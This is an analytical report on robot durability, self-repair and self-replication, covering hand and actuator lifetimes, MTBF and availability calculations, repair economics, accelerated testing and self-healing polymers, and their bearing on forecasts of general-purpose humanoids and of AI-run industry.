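# Self-repair and self-replication in robots, and what they mean for forecasts of general-purpose humanoids

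## Decide which ability is being forecast

A humanoid robot has a roughly human form, with legs, arms and hands, and works in places and with tools designed for people. A general-purpose humanoid could do most manual jobs a person can, without being rebuilt for each one. No such robot exists yet, though companies have begun to sell humanoids for a few factory and warehouse tasks. Forecasts of when general-purpose humanoids will arrive differ by decades.

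One reason to expect a long wait for general-purpose humanoids is that living bodies repair much of their own damage and make new bodies, while robots need people to fix them and factories to build them. How much this holds robots back depends on what is being forecast. Predicting when a robot will load trucks with a technician standing by is very different from predicting when a robot industry will run without people, and arguments about "humanoids" often switch between the two.

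### What a humanoid consists of, and who looks after it

*Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) defines a full humanoid as having at least a torso, a head and neck that carry sensors, two arms that can work together, two walking legs, and hands that can move an object within their grip. A robot with wheels instead of legs, or without dexterous hands, falls into one of the paper's lesser classes.

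Much of what wears out in such a body is in its actuators. An actuator is the unit that moves a joint, usually a motor with gears, bearings and a position sensor. *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.3-metre humanoid whose elbow actuator weighs 410 grams. The motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a reducer (precision gearing, here small gears circling a central one) slows the rotation by a factor of 72 and increases the force. At the elbow's top speed of 65 revolutions a minute, the motor turns almost 4,700 times a minute. The joint delivers up to 40 newton-metres, enough to hold up about 13 kilograms at the end of a 30-centimetre forearm. The same model of actuator also moves the ankle, so the two joints can share spares. Ning and colleagues designed their own actuators, but some builders buy them. *AGILOped* (2025), the plan for an open-source research humanoid,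 calls for ten ready-made units at $545 each.

Hands fit the same machinery into far less space. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a hand by where its motors sit, how force reaches the fingers, its joints, its sensing, and how easy it is to maintain. Many hands have fewer motors than joints, including those on the two-armed robot in *AthenaZero* (2026). That robot has 22 actuators for 27 joints.

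The rest is sensors, wiring, a computer, a frame and a battery. Cables carry power and data past the joints and flex when the joints bend. In the android described in *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026), custom boards drive the motors of the head, neck, wrists and hands over a controller area network, a shared data line common in cars. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts actuators at 40 to 60 percent of the cost of parts, sensing at 10 to 20 percent, computing at 10 to 15 percent, and the frame and battery at 5 to 10 percent each.

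Atlas, a robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, does little of its own upkeep today. According to the company's *atlas spec sheet* (2026), the robot runs for four hours on a battery, or two with heavy lifting, then walks to a charging station and swaps the battery itself in about three minutes. The sheet lists no other upkeep that the robot does for itself. Boston Dynamics says that people can replace a limb on site in under five minutes, and it promises to train and certify customers' maintenance staff. The "customer self-repair certification" on the spec sheet refers to repairs by the customer. Here, self-repair means restoring lost function without human labour, whether one machine mends itself or robots mend each other.

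People also build the robots, using ordinary factory machinery. Hyundai, the first customer for Atlas, plans a plant that could make thousands of robots a year.

### What a living body does instead

The human body maintains itself continuously. *The Red Blood Cell–Liver Axis* estimates that it replaces about 200 billion red blood cells a day, nearly 1 percent of those in circulation. Skin closes over a cut. A broken bone heals through a longer sequence, which Staubli, ten Ham and colleagues (2026) review in *Fracture healing*. Blood clots at the break and immune cells clear the debris. A soft bridge of cartilage forms, and rough bone then replaces it. In the longest stage, cells dissolve and rebuild that bone until its shape suits the loads on it. In *A finite element study for tibial fractures*, a shinbone reaches initial healing at 12 weeks and continues remodelling until week 90.

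No part of Atlas does anything like this, but the body's ability to repair itself is also limited. Staubli and colleagues report that roughly 5 to 10 percent of fractures heal late or not at all, even with modern medical care. Heart muscle hardly renews itself. Derks, Rode and colleagues (2024), in *A Latent Cardiomyocyte Regeneration Potential in Human Heart Disease*, estimate that a healthy heart renews about 0.5 percent of its muscle cells a year. They dated cells from failing hearts using the carbon-14 that Cold War bomb tests had left in the DNA, and found a rate 18 to 50 times lower.

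Joint cartilage is the living tissue most like a robot's bearings, and it is among the worst at healing. It has no blood supply, and *Material‐Assisted Strategies for Osteochondral Defect Repair* reports that cartilage's main collagen has a half-life of 117 years, which may be why adults cannot rebuild the collagen network once it tears. The tissue that grows back is often mechanically inferior, according to *The use of molecular cues to regenerate musculoskeletal tissues*.

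The New York Times (2024) reported an Australian estimate that a human pregnancy takes almost 50,000 kilocalories, and *Maternal Energetic Strategies During Pregnancy* (Sadhir, 2025) gives 77,000 to 88,000 for industrialised countries. These estimates equal 58 to 102 kilowatt-hours, about what an electric car's battery holds, and the same food also supplies the materials to build the baby. The child then needs many years of food and care before it can do a day's work. But the mother's body contains all the equipment for making a new body, whereas the equipment for making a robot is spread across mines, steelworks, chip plants and assembly halls in many countries.

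### Four abilities under one name

A forecast about humanoids, repair and reproduction could be about any of these:

1. A people-maintained humanoid. The robot does useful work; people service it, and people run the factories that build it.
2. A robot-maintained fleet. Robots find and fix each other's faults, with spare parts that people still make.
3. A self-copying industry. Robots, factories and mines together make more robots, factories and mines without human labour.
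4. An organism-like machine. A single machine heals its own damage and builds another like itself out of raw materials.

The last two are both self-replication, which means making working copies without human labour, but a whole system does one and a single machine does the other. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, list self-repair and self-replication among the properties that living systems have and traditional technologies lack. Nobody disputes that single machines lack them, but a large system of machines might get the same results by other means. The roboticist Jonathan Roberts (2023), in *Our future could be full of undying, self-repairing robots*, contrasts one robot that lives forever with a colony that survives by replacing its members. Human society is closer to the colony, because people die eventually even if surgeons replace their hips, but the population continues.

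The example of a worn elbow makes the four abilities easier to tell apart. It comes from *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Lee imagines a robot that works for only a week before it has to go back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has ground down. Suppose the gear teeth have worn, so the joint has some play and the hand misses what it reaches for.

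When people maintain a humanoid, a technician fits a new arm in five minutes and sends the old one to a workbench, where somebody replaces the actuator. This ability requires only that elbows fail rarely enough, and cost little enough to fix, for the robot's owner to profit. Lee argues that a failure every week would ruin the business, and he is surely right, but a harder gear or a cheaper swap would solve that problem without the elbow having to repair itself.

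In a robot-maintained fleet, robots do the same job without a technician. A robot has to detect the fault, perhaps from a rise in motor current, and fetch the right spare. It then has to support the arm while undoing the screws and connectors, fit the new part, and check that the joint's angle readings are correct. Quick-change limbs make this easier, but unless a robot can also open the old arm and replace the actuator inside, the fleet uses up a whole arm for every worn gear. Either way, the fleet still depends on a factory run by people for its actuators.

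The hard part for a self-copying industry is making the parts that come in the crates. It must make the copper windings, magnets, hardened gears, bearings and grease, as well as the chips in the position sensor and motor controller. It must also make and repair the machines that make these parts. The chips alone require lithography machines, silicon wafers and quartz mines. The share of all this that a system supplies for itself is called its closure. If new robots were cheap enough, such an industry could do without repairing elbows, because it could scrap a robot with a bad elbow and build another. Lee concedes a small-scale version of this: if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could tolerate weekly breakdowns and constantly repair or replace them.

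An organism-like machine would restore its elbow's gear teeth in place, using material it had taken in, and could also build a complete second robot. This repair would exceed what the human body can do in the same joint, since elbow cartilage does not grow back properly.

### What a missing ability can delay

If an ability's requirements become available in years t₁, t₂, … tₙ, the ability arrives no earlier than the latest of those years, and anything that isn't a requirement has no effect on the date.

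Suppose, using invented dates, that good enough hands arrive in 2031, durable elbows in 2033, robots that can replace each other's actuators in 2036, and mines and chip plants that run without people in 2055. A humanoid maintained by people could then arrive in 2033, a fleet maintained by robots in 2036, and an industry that copies itself in 2055. These three dates would stay the same even if self-healing metal were never developed.

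This is why "bodies heal and robots don't" is a weak argument against useful humanoids. Lee suggests that the human hand might keep an advantage at certain tasks because flesh repairs itself and steel doesn't, though he says he isn't sure. He also points out that nobody knows how to build a literal bird, with a bird's energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch. Airlines don't need one, because mechanics maintain their aircraft, which don't heal either. If people maintain a humanoid, its inability to heal matters only because it adds to repair costs, which depend on how often the robot fails and how much each failure costs. Lee's objection about repair costs is much stronger than his objection about healing.

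It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and read too much into the launch of Atlas. The launch is evidence that humanoids maintained by people are coming, but it is very weak evidence that mines and chip plants will run themselves.

For general-purpose humanoids, however, the gap between the first ability on the list and the second may be short. Changing an actuator is a manual job, as is a good deal of assembly work, so a robot that could do most manual jobs a person can would probably be able to fix another robot's elbow. The gap could be very long for a humanoid that only moves boxes. The self-copying industry is further off in both cases, because it needs enormous numbers of robots working in every trade.

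The abilities also need not arrive in the order listed. Cotra thinks AI might bypass the robot route through some biologically inspired technology, perhaps small semi-biological machines that copy themselves. Something like the fourth ability would then arrive before the third. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could plausibly take a new paradigm and decades of work.

### Where self-sufficient AI belongs

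Cotra and Lee are debating a particular version of the self-copying industry. In an early 2026 essay, Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems and supporting physical infrastructure that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips the AIs run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. Copying software from one computer to another is different because it produces no new hardware.

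Her definition is stricter than the third item on the list in two ways. A self-copying industry might still have human owners who decide what it makes, whereas self-sufficient AI must do all its own thinking, including finding new resources when the old ones run out. Self-sufficient AI also has to be in place already. If AI systems had the skill to run power plants but people still ran them, the AIs might not be able to build and deploy enough robots in time to save the grid. But the definition doesn't require any machine to heal or to look like a person. Cotra expects general-purpose robots of some kind to do the mining, building and repairs, while Lee thinks replacing people altogether will take humanoids. Cotra gives better-than-even odds of self-sufficient AI within ten years, and Lee's median is fifty years.

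A weaker milestone closes part of that gap. Cotra proposes asking how many people an AI population would still need, for instance a thousand unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee agrees that AI could direct people this way a decade or more before robots replace them, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of them. If the industry needs something from a mine in Chile, he says, somebody has to be at that mine for the 1 percent of the work a robot can't do. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and she finds it plausible that the number could fall to thousands while millions of robots do the rest. She also expects a confusing period in which people still do odd jobs and nobody can tell how replaceable they are. A forecast of a self-copying industry therefore needs to state how many people may still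 be working there when the forecaster counts it as having arrived.

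## Measure how long a robot body lasts and what its upkeep costs

All four abilities depend partly on how often a robot's body breaks and how much work repairs take. A forecaster can quantify both, though robot makers publish only some of the necessary figures.

### How a humanoid breaks

Most damage comes from repetition. Repeated bending at a joint eventually cracks the copper strands in its cables. Reflex, a Brooklyn company whose robot has two arms on a wheeled base, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, Hindustan Times reports. That target is reasonable, because a joint that bends once every three seconds reaches it in about 16,700 hours, or a little over four years of two shifts each weekday.

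Gears lose metal where their teeth rub, and the joint develops play. Half a degree of play in an elbow moves the end of a 30-centimetre forearm by 2.6 millimetres, enough to miss a screw hole. Bearings pit because their balls keep rolling over the same metal, and they wear faster once the grease dries out. Vibration loosens connectors, and rough objects wear away the soft skin over touch sensors. Batteries lose capacity with each charge. A robot that works 20 hours a day on a four-hour battery needs five charges a day, so a pack good for 1,000 full charges would last 200 days.

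Many dexterous hands move their fingers with cords called tendons, which let designers fit many joints into a small space. Zhang Zhengtao, chairman of the new Chinese hand maker Zhongke Huisi, says in an interview that the cords tend to slacken and are hard to maintain (杨, 2026, *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？*).

Falls and knocks damage a robot all at once, and gearing makes the damage worse. Behind a reducer with a ratio of 72, like the one in the elbow described earlier, the motor's rotor resists a sudden push as though its inertia were 72², or about 5,200, times larger, so the gear teeth take the shock. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, has built impact protection into every joint of its newest hand, according to HK01's *宇樹新一代AI機械手Dex5-S登場！1:1真人手大小 擰樽蓋剪紙靈活*. Other makers rely partly on rules for owners. AgiBot's maintenance manual, *OmniHand 灵动款 2025 灵巧手&OmniHand 专业款 2025 灵巧手 维护手册* (2026),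 forbids them to let the hand grasp anything too heavy, hot, sharp, rough or corrosive, or touch liquid or dust without protection. A hand with those restrictions cannot yet do most manual jobs.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes what broke in factory work. The company's Figure 02 robots loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant for more than 1,250 hours, and the forearm failed more than any other part. It packs three joints into a tight space that is hard to cool, along with a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist. For the next model, Figure 03, the engineers removed the board and the moving cables, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. Redesigns like this, which remove parts that can break, may do more for humanoids in the near term than self-healing materials will.

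### A dropped package is not a broken robot

A robot can fail at its task even when all its parts are working. In March 2026 a Xiaomi humanoid spent three hours supplying nuts at a station in an electric-car factory and succeeded 90.2 percent of the time. By July Xiaomi reported a success rate of 98 percent, compared with about 99 percent for people. Chip.pl (2026) calculates that at one cycle every 76 seconds, or about 379 cycles in an eight-hour shift, the robot would fail nearly eight times and a person nearly four. On two newer tasks, sorting flexible console panels and folding empty containers, the robot's success rate was still 90 percent.

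These figures measure skill, not durability. Chip.pl points out that nobody outside Xiaomi knows how often the robot needed servicing or how often people had to step in. This matters for forecasting because skill and durability improve in different ways. Xiaomi cut its failure rate almost fivefold in four months, presumably through better software. A company can copy better software to every robot it owns overnight, but somebody has to replace worn gears one at a time.

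Figure's package-sorting run in May 2026 shows that hardware reliability and task accuracy can differ widely. Three Figure 03 robots took turns at a conveyor belt for 200 hours and turned 249,560 packages barcode-down. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, reported no hardware failures, according to heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, although the robots dropped some packages and misplaced others. The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026) reports that Adcock's goal was to turn only 90 percent of packages over correctly. That might be enough for a demonstration, but Aaron Parness of Amazon Robotics told a Boston conference the same month that 90 percent is meaningless to anyone deploying hundreds of robots, 머니투데이 (2026) reports. He said that in a warehouse that ships a million items a day, even a one-in-a-million error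 happens daily.

Failed tasks also take up people's time, probably more than breakdowns do at present. If Xiaomi's robot broke down once every 500 hours, then at a 98 percent success rate it would fail about 470 cycles between breakdowns. Unless the robot could correct its own mistakes, the person picking up the nuts would have much more work than the mechanic.

### From one part to a whole body

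Engineers calculate mean time between failures (MTBF) by dividing a fleet's total operating hours by the number of breakdowns that needed repair. Availability, the share of time a machine is fit to work, also depends on how long repairs take:

availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + average repair time)

A robot that would otherwise work round the clock but breaks every 500 hours is available 99.98 percent of the time if a technician can swap the broken limb in five minutes, as Boston Dynamics promises for Atlas. Availability falls to 95 percent if the repair takes a day, and to 75 percent if the robot has to go back to the factory for a week.

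Availability depends only on the ratio of MTBF to repair time, so halving the repair time helps exactly as much as doubling the MTBF. That is one reason to focus on quick repairs. Two engineers at Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, recommend setting a target for availability and rank shorter repair times above preventing failures (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*). But their talk is mostly about software and networks, where a repair uses up no parts. When a robot's hand is replaced, the new hand costs the same however quickly it is fitted.

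A body has many parts, and their failure rates add up. If the failure of any part stops the robot, and parts fail independently at a steady rate, then:

1 ÷ MTBF of the body = 1 ÷ MTBF of part 1 + 1 ÷ MTBF of part 2 + …

Suppose a humanoid has 40 actuators, each with an MTBF of 20,000 hours. One actuator running non-stop would average more than two years between failures. With 40 of them, the body would break down every 20,000 ÷ 40 = 500 hours on average, or about every six weeks at two eight-hour shifts a day, five days a week.

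Adding two hands that last 330 hours each, roughly a month of those shifts, cuts the body's MTBF to 124 hours. Eliminating actuator failures would raise that only to 165 hours, while eliminating hand failures would restore the full 500. A tougher knee or a better reducer should therefore hardly change a forecast while the hands fail this much more often than the other parts.

An MTBF isn't a lifespan, because at a steady failure rate 63 percent of those actuators would fail before they reached 20,000 hours. Gears and cables fail rarely at first and then often as they wear out, so an owner can avoid many unexpected failures by replacing them on a schedule. A large fleet with parts of every age will still need spares at about the average rate. Not every fault stops the robot. Figure has written software that lets a robot carry on at reduced performance after a minor fault, and a humanoid with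 a stuck neck can probably still move boxes.

Agility is the most open of the American companies because it is going public, but even its figures don't show how reliable its robots are. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) reports from the company's filing that Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. Calculating MTBF would also require a count of breakdowns, and calculating downtime would require repair times. Agility's target for the next model, Digit v5, is to work 20 hours a day, or 83 percent of the time, which would leave four hours for both charging and repairs. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* advises buyers to ask vendors about downtime.

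Figure's 200 hours without a hardware failure are better evidence, but there are too few of them. The robots handled a package every 2.9 seconds, so one robot was working at a time and the 200 hours are the total for all three. If breakdowns come at random, the chance of seeing none in 200 hours is e^(−200/MTBF), where MTBF is the mean time between failures. That chance is 67 percent if the MTBF is 500 hours and still 14 percent if it is 100. At 95 percent confidence, the run rules out only an MTBF below about 67 hours. At BMW, Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" over 1,250 hours. A robot with an MTBF of 500 hours would break down two or three times on average over that period, which the company could well describe as minimal.

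### Hands wear out first

The most quoted evidence on how long robot hands last comes from 彭 (2026), *人形机器人的寿命短板*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A manager at a robot company, given the pseudonym Wang Hao, said that hands bought from Inspire Robots broke after lifting 5-kilogram loads about 50 times. Inspire replied that the case was extreme and unrepresentative, and that its tests under load run for up to a million cycles. It shipped more than 10,000 hands to about 700 customers in 2025, so one customer's experience is weak evidence of how long the average hand lasts. Wang was fairly forgiving because a pair costs less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,500).

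Dong Qinpeng, who leads robot development at the warehouse-automation company Geek+, told 彭 that a warehouse robot has to grip things 8,000 to 10,000 times a day, and that hands from the leading makers last 300,000 to 500,000 grips. At that rate, a hand would last 30 to 62 days. These are simple hands with few joints. Zhang told 杨 that hands with many joints and a sense of touch last from a few weeks to two or three months in continuous factory work. 时代财经's *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026), an article about Tesla's Optimus humanoid, gives a life of six weeks for a hand that costs over $6,000.

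Dong and Zhang both have products to sell. Geek+ had just launched a robot with a sturdier three-fingered hand, and Zhang's company was announcing a hand whose cords a person can change in three minutes. Still, their estimates are close to each other and fit the makers' own claims surprisingly well. HK01's *中國攻破機械手技術 百萬天價降至萬元 核心零件實現全面國產化* quotes a Chinese economist who puts the life of Chinese-made hands above a million uses. Zhang's company promises a million fault-free movements across its whole range, according to 聯合新聞網's *靈巧手成具身智慧新戰場 藍思科技推37關節自由度產品* (2026). At Dong's pace, a million grips take 100 to 125 days. Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* advertises more than 450,000 durability test cycles, which would take 45 to 56 days at the same pace. So the disagreement is mostly about whether a hand lasts one month or four. AgiBot guarantees its hands for six months, but only against defects in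 manufacturing and materials, and the guarantee lapses if the owner takes the hand apart.

Wang thinks a hand should survive ten thousand uses to be acceptable in industry, but at Dong's pace a busy warehouse robot would reach that number in about a day. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at a warehouse in Georgia, which is less than two weeks' worth of grips at that pace. In Figure's 200-hour run, each robot handled about 83,000 packages on average, so a hand that lasts 300,000 grips would easily have lasted the whole run.

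Simpler grippers avoid these problems in some jobs. Two-fingered grippers have basically no problem with lifespan, according to Dong, but they can't pick up everything in a warehouse that stocks a million kinds of goods. In *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* (Tuddenham, 2026), Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says that customers care more about load and durability than about human-like dexterity, and that a simpler gripper has been ideal so far. That helps humanoids that move boxes, but a general-purpose humanoid has to tie knots, plug in connectors and use tools, and the hands that might do such work wear out in weeks.

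### The price of a new hand every month

Whether a short-lived hand is affordable depends on how much the robot saves in labor costs. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, puts the full cost of an American warehouse worker at about $24 to $28 an hour, including either taxes and benefits or an agency's markup. At $26 an hour, a robot that does a person's work for 330 hours a month saves its owner $8,580 a month. The table compares this saving with the cost of keeping two working hands on the robot. It uses an exchange rate of 6.74 yuan to the dollar, which is implied by Crowe's figures for Unitree's share sale, and assumes that both hands wear out equally fast.

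| Hands | Price of a pair | Assumed life | Cost per month | Share of wage saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | $1,500 | 1 month | $1,500 | 17% |
| Mid-priced | $12,000 | 1 month | $12,000 | 140% |
| Mid-priced | $12,000 | 6 weeks | $8,700 | 101% |
| Many joints, with touch | $44,500 | 2 months | $22,300 | 259% |
| Mid-priced | $12,000 | 1 year | $1,000 | 12% |

The mid-priced hand costs $6,000, which is close to 时代财经's figure and to the 39,900 yuan that Unitree charges for the basic version of its 22-joint hand. Replacing a pair every month costs more than employing the worker. Lee's objection about repair costs is therefore correct for such hands in 2026, at least in high-volume picking. The low-cost pair would be affordable if it really lasted the month.

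The wage a robot saves has to cover the rest of its body as well as its hands. Sankar estimates from Agility's filing that a Digit costs about $240,000 over five years: $150,000 in parts, $15,000 to deliver and install, and $15,000 a year to service. That comes to $4,000 a month, which leaves $4,580 of the monthly wage for hands. A $12,000 pair would have to last 2.6 months to break even, if the robot is as fast as a person and needs no supervision. Hands that now last one to two months would need to last 1.3 to 2.6 times as long. A few years of ordinary engineering could close that gap, and so could cheaper hands. The maker of a million-cycle hand has already closed it if the hand performs as well in a warehouse as it does on the test bench.

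The $15,000 a year for service and the five-year life are both planning assumptions, and the service figure is for a robot with simple grippers. In 2025 Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment, most of which is robots working for customers. The equipment was valued at $15.9 million at the end of the year. Sankar reads the write-off as older robots leaving service before their five years were up. They may have been obsolete rather than worn out, but the cost to the owner is the same. If a Digit lasted only two and a half years, building and installing it would cost $5,500 a month instead of $2,750, and the increase would use up more than half of the money left for hands.

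### When a fleet can look after itself

Without human technicians, robots have to spend some of their working hours on upkeep. Let h be the average number of hours of robot repair work caused by one hour of robot operation, including finding the fault, fetching and fitting the part, testing the result, and any failed attempts. A fleet that operates for H hours in total, including time spent on repairs, needs hH hours for repairs and has (1 − h)H hours left for everything else.

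So h must be below 1. At h = 1 the robots only repair each other, and above 1 the repair backlog grows until they all stop. To get W hours of useful work, the owner needs W ÷ (1 − h) hours of operation. The owner therefore needs 11 percent more robots than if repairs took no robot time when h is 0.1, twice as many when h is 0.5, and ten times as many when h is 0.9.

This condition is fairly easy to meet. The humanoid whose hands lasted a month broke down every 124 hours. If a person could fix each breakdown in an hour and a robot took ten times as long, h would be 10 ÷ 124, or 0.08. Even Lee's robot, whose elbow wears out in a week, would meet it, with an h of 0.06, if it worked round the clock and another robot could fix it in ten hours.

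As a rough check, Agility's $15,000 annual service budget would buy 300 hours of technician time if all of it were spent on labor at an assumed $50 an hour. The robot works about 3,960 hours a year, so it would need 0.076 hours of human repair work per operating hour. Robots doing the same repairs could take up to 13 times as long as the technicians before h, the repair hours per operating hour, reached 1.

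Fleets can't maintain themselves today because robots lack the skill, not because repairs would take too many hours. Tuddenham reports that, as of April 2026, technicians could change the tools on the ends of Digit's arms but Digit couldn't change them itself. A site also needs at least one spare pair of working hands, since a lone robot with two broken hands can't repair itself, whatever the value of h.

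The condition becomes much harder to meet once robots have to make the spare parts too. If m is the hours of robot work that go into the parts used up in one hour of operation, h + m must be below 1. If the $6,000 price of a hand were all labour at $26 an hour, each hand would take about 230 hours of work to make, and a pair 460. A pair that wore out after 330 hours would take more work to make than it could do. Real prices also include materials, equipment, skilled wages and profit, so 460 hours is probably too high, and automation should bring it down. But the example shows how short-lived hands, which are a nuisance for a fleet that buys its spares, could make it impossible for an industry that has to make its own to sustain itself.

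### Why proof takes years

Durability also affects dates more directly, because testing it takes time. At one bend a second, day and night, 20 million bends take 231 days. If the wire breaks at 15 million, the engineers have spent 174 days finding out that they need a different wire, and they have to test the new one from the beginning.

Testing many robots at once helps find random faults, such as a badly soldered joint, but not parts that wear out after long use. A fleet of 350 robots, about as many Figure 03s as Figure had built by April 2026, could accumulate 60,000 robot-hours in nine days by running 20 hours a day. That is plenty for finding random faults. But each robot would have run for only 180 hours, so the test would not reveal gears that wear out at 5,000 hours.

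Accelerated testing shortens the wait by making conditions worse. Figure's reliability team has high-temperature ovens and dedicated actuator testers for this purpose, as Figure's *BotQ* describes. Engineers use three main methods:

- **Speed.** Bending the wire five times a second cuts 231 days to 46. The limit is that fast bending heats the wire, and a hot wire may fail in a different way.
- **Load.** The life of a ball bearing falls with roughly the cube of the load, so twice the load wears it out in an eighth of the time. Too much load dents the metal outright, which says little about normal wear.
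- **Heat.** Many chemical kinds of ageing speed up by a factor of exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)], where T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin, E is the energy barrier of the reaction and k is Boltzmann's constant. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for electronics, going from 40 to 85°C makes a part age about 26 times faster. The same heat would ruin a battery and thin the grease.

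All three require engineers to already know what will fail. They can't help engineers discover any sooner that cardboard dust gets into the knuckles, or that workers lean on the robot at lunch. Figure says that running more robots for longer revealed failures that hadn't shown up at a smaller scale. AgiBot also ran into unexpected problems when it put its G2 robots into a tablet factory in December 2025. AgiBot partner Yao Maoqing told 彭 that the company arrived full of confidence and then had to fix dozens of problems in hardware, software and communications.

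Rapid progress makes long service records even rarer. Figure retired its Figure 02 robots after an 11-month deployment because Figure 03 was better. The first Digit v5 robots are due to reach customers in December 2026, so none will complete five years of ordinary use before the end of 2031, and by then Agility will probably be selling a different model. Parts used in successive models can build up longer records than any whole robot.

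The delay affects large fleets more than first sales. Alberto Rodriguez, who leads Atlas at Boston Dynamics, warned at the Boston conference that robots will become a headache for a company that builds hundreds of thousands of them before making them reliable enough. A customer who rents can start much sooner. Agility charges $8,500 a month, including maintenance, and keeps ownership of the robot, so it bears most of the risk of an early breakdown. Sankar expects the lenders who might finance such fleets to test the five-year assumption. Thousands of humanoids will therefore probably be at work before anyone has proved that they last, but millions are less likely.

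### Cars don't heal either

Cars and factory robot arms, like aircraft, are useful even though they can't heal. Yao says customers want to buy a robot as they would a car, and have it work when it arrives. But a humanoid would build up running hours much faster than a car does. A car that covers 150,000 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour has run for 5,000 hours, and a humanoid on two shifts passes that in 15 months.

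Industrial arms are a better comparison, since many of them work around the clock. A typical arm has six main joints. With the same 20,000-hour actuators as the humanoid above, it would break down every 3,300 hours instead of every 500. It is also bolted to the floor, so it can't fall over. It runs on mains power and usually holds a simple tool. A humanoid has none of these advantages, but it can work where people do.

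Humanoid makers can copy cars by concentrating wear in parts that are cheap and easy to change. Tyres and brake pads wear out quickly, but they spare the expensive parts. Zhang's three-minute cord change follows the same idea. He says the new cord costs almost nothing, and if cords were the only parts that wore out, the monthly bill for hands would nearly disappear. But the motors, gears and touch sensors in the fingers also wear, and nobody has yet shown that they last much longer than the cords.

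## Compare the ways of repairing a robot without people

Every repair has five steps: detect the fault, locate it, get material or a part, fit it, and check the result. A robot that can't do all five still needs a person. For example, when a cord in a robot's hand goes slack, a technician notices the weak finger, finds the slack cord, fetches a new one, threads it in and tests the grip.

Engineers have automated finding faults much further than fixing them. *Efficient task and path planning for maintenance automation using a robot system* (Friedrich, Csiszar and colleagues, 2025, manuscript from 2017) contrasts the many studies of fault diagnosis with a "technology gap" in restoring the machine afterwards. In *Maintenance automation* (2025, manuscript from 2022), Friedrich still knew of no practical solution. Researchers have since made progress with materials that heal, modules that robots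 can swap, robots that use tools, and software that works around damage.

### Materials that heal

A cut in ordinary rubber permanently breaks the links between its long molecules, whereas the links in a self-healing polymer can form again. Seppe Terryn of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) tested his self-healing polymer on a gripper, a robot hand and an artificial muscle, all soft and driven by air pressure. Heating a cut to 80°C loosens the links, which lets the molecules move and fill the gap. As the material cools, the links form again across the cut. VUB reports that the cut closes in 40 minutes and the part fully recovers overnight.

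The review *Bioinspired soft robotics* (2023) gives healing times of 1 to 72 hours for this kind of material, with 93.4 to 99 percent of its stiffness recovered. A healed part can bend normally but still tear sooner than before. *Toward Autonomous Self-Healing in Soft Robotics* (Kashef Tabrizian, Terryn and Vanderborght) reports that one healed gripper from the Brussels group worked again but had a slightly shorter life than a new one.

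Some polymers heal without heat. *Room Temperature Self-Healing in Soft Pneumatic Robotics* (Terryn, Brancart and colleagues, 2020) describes one whose molecules move enough at room temperature to heal it. *Ultra-stretchable and Self-Healable Vitrimers with Tuneable Damping and Mechanical Response* (2025) reports that a cut in another polymer was hard to see after 24 hours, although the fully hardened version would need heat. Polymers that heal unaided are usually so soft that a gear made of one would fold up under load. Kashef Tabrizian and colleagues report stiffnesses usually below 1 megapascal, compared with about 200,000 for steel.

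Even soft robots usually need human help to heal, according to Kashef Tabrizian and colleagues, who divide the process into detecting the damage, cleaning it, closing the gap, healing the material and checking the result. Dirt keeps the two faces of a cut apart. Synthetic material can't grow to fill the gap, so something has to push the faces together soon after the cut. Otherwise the loose bonds on each face join up with their neighbours and can no longer bridge the cut. To close cuts, the Brussels group embeds wires of an alloy that shortens when heated. A current through the wires pulls a millimetre-wide gap shut and warms the polymer at the same time.

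Adding a sensor can let a robot do more of the repair without a person. The University of Cambridge's *Self-healing robotic gripper could be the future of sustainable soft robotics* describes a gripper from Cambridge and Brussels that detects damage with a pressure sensor and heals in about nine minutes at 70°C using its own heater.

The artificial muscle in Krings, McManigal and Markvicka (2025), in *Intelligent Self-Healing Artificial Muscle*, goes further still. Eric Markvicka's laboratory at the University of Nebraska built it from inflatable silicone chambers, a layer of plastic that melts when hot, and a skin full of liquid-metal droplets about a tenth of a millimetre across. Four conducting lines run through the skin. The repair works as follows:

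1. The droplets don't touch each other, so no current flows between the lines. A knife bursts some of them, and the metal runs together and connects two or more lines. The new connection reveals that there is a cut, and which lines it joins reveals roughly where.
2. With the pressure released, a current of 0.5 amps flows through the new connection. Its resistance is higher than that of the lines, so it becomes the hottest spot, at over 210°C. The plastic melts and seals the hole in about two minutes.
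3. A stronger current then breaks the metal connection, which resets the sensor for the next cut.

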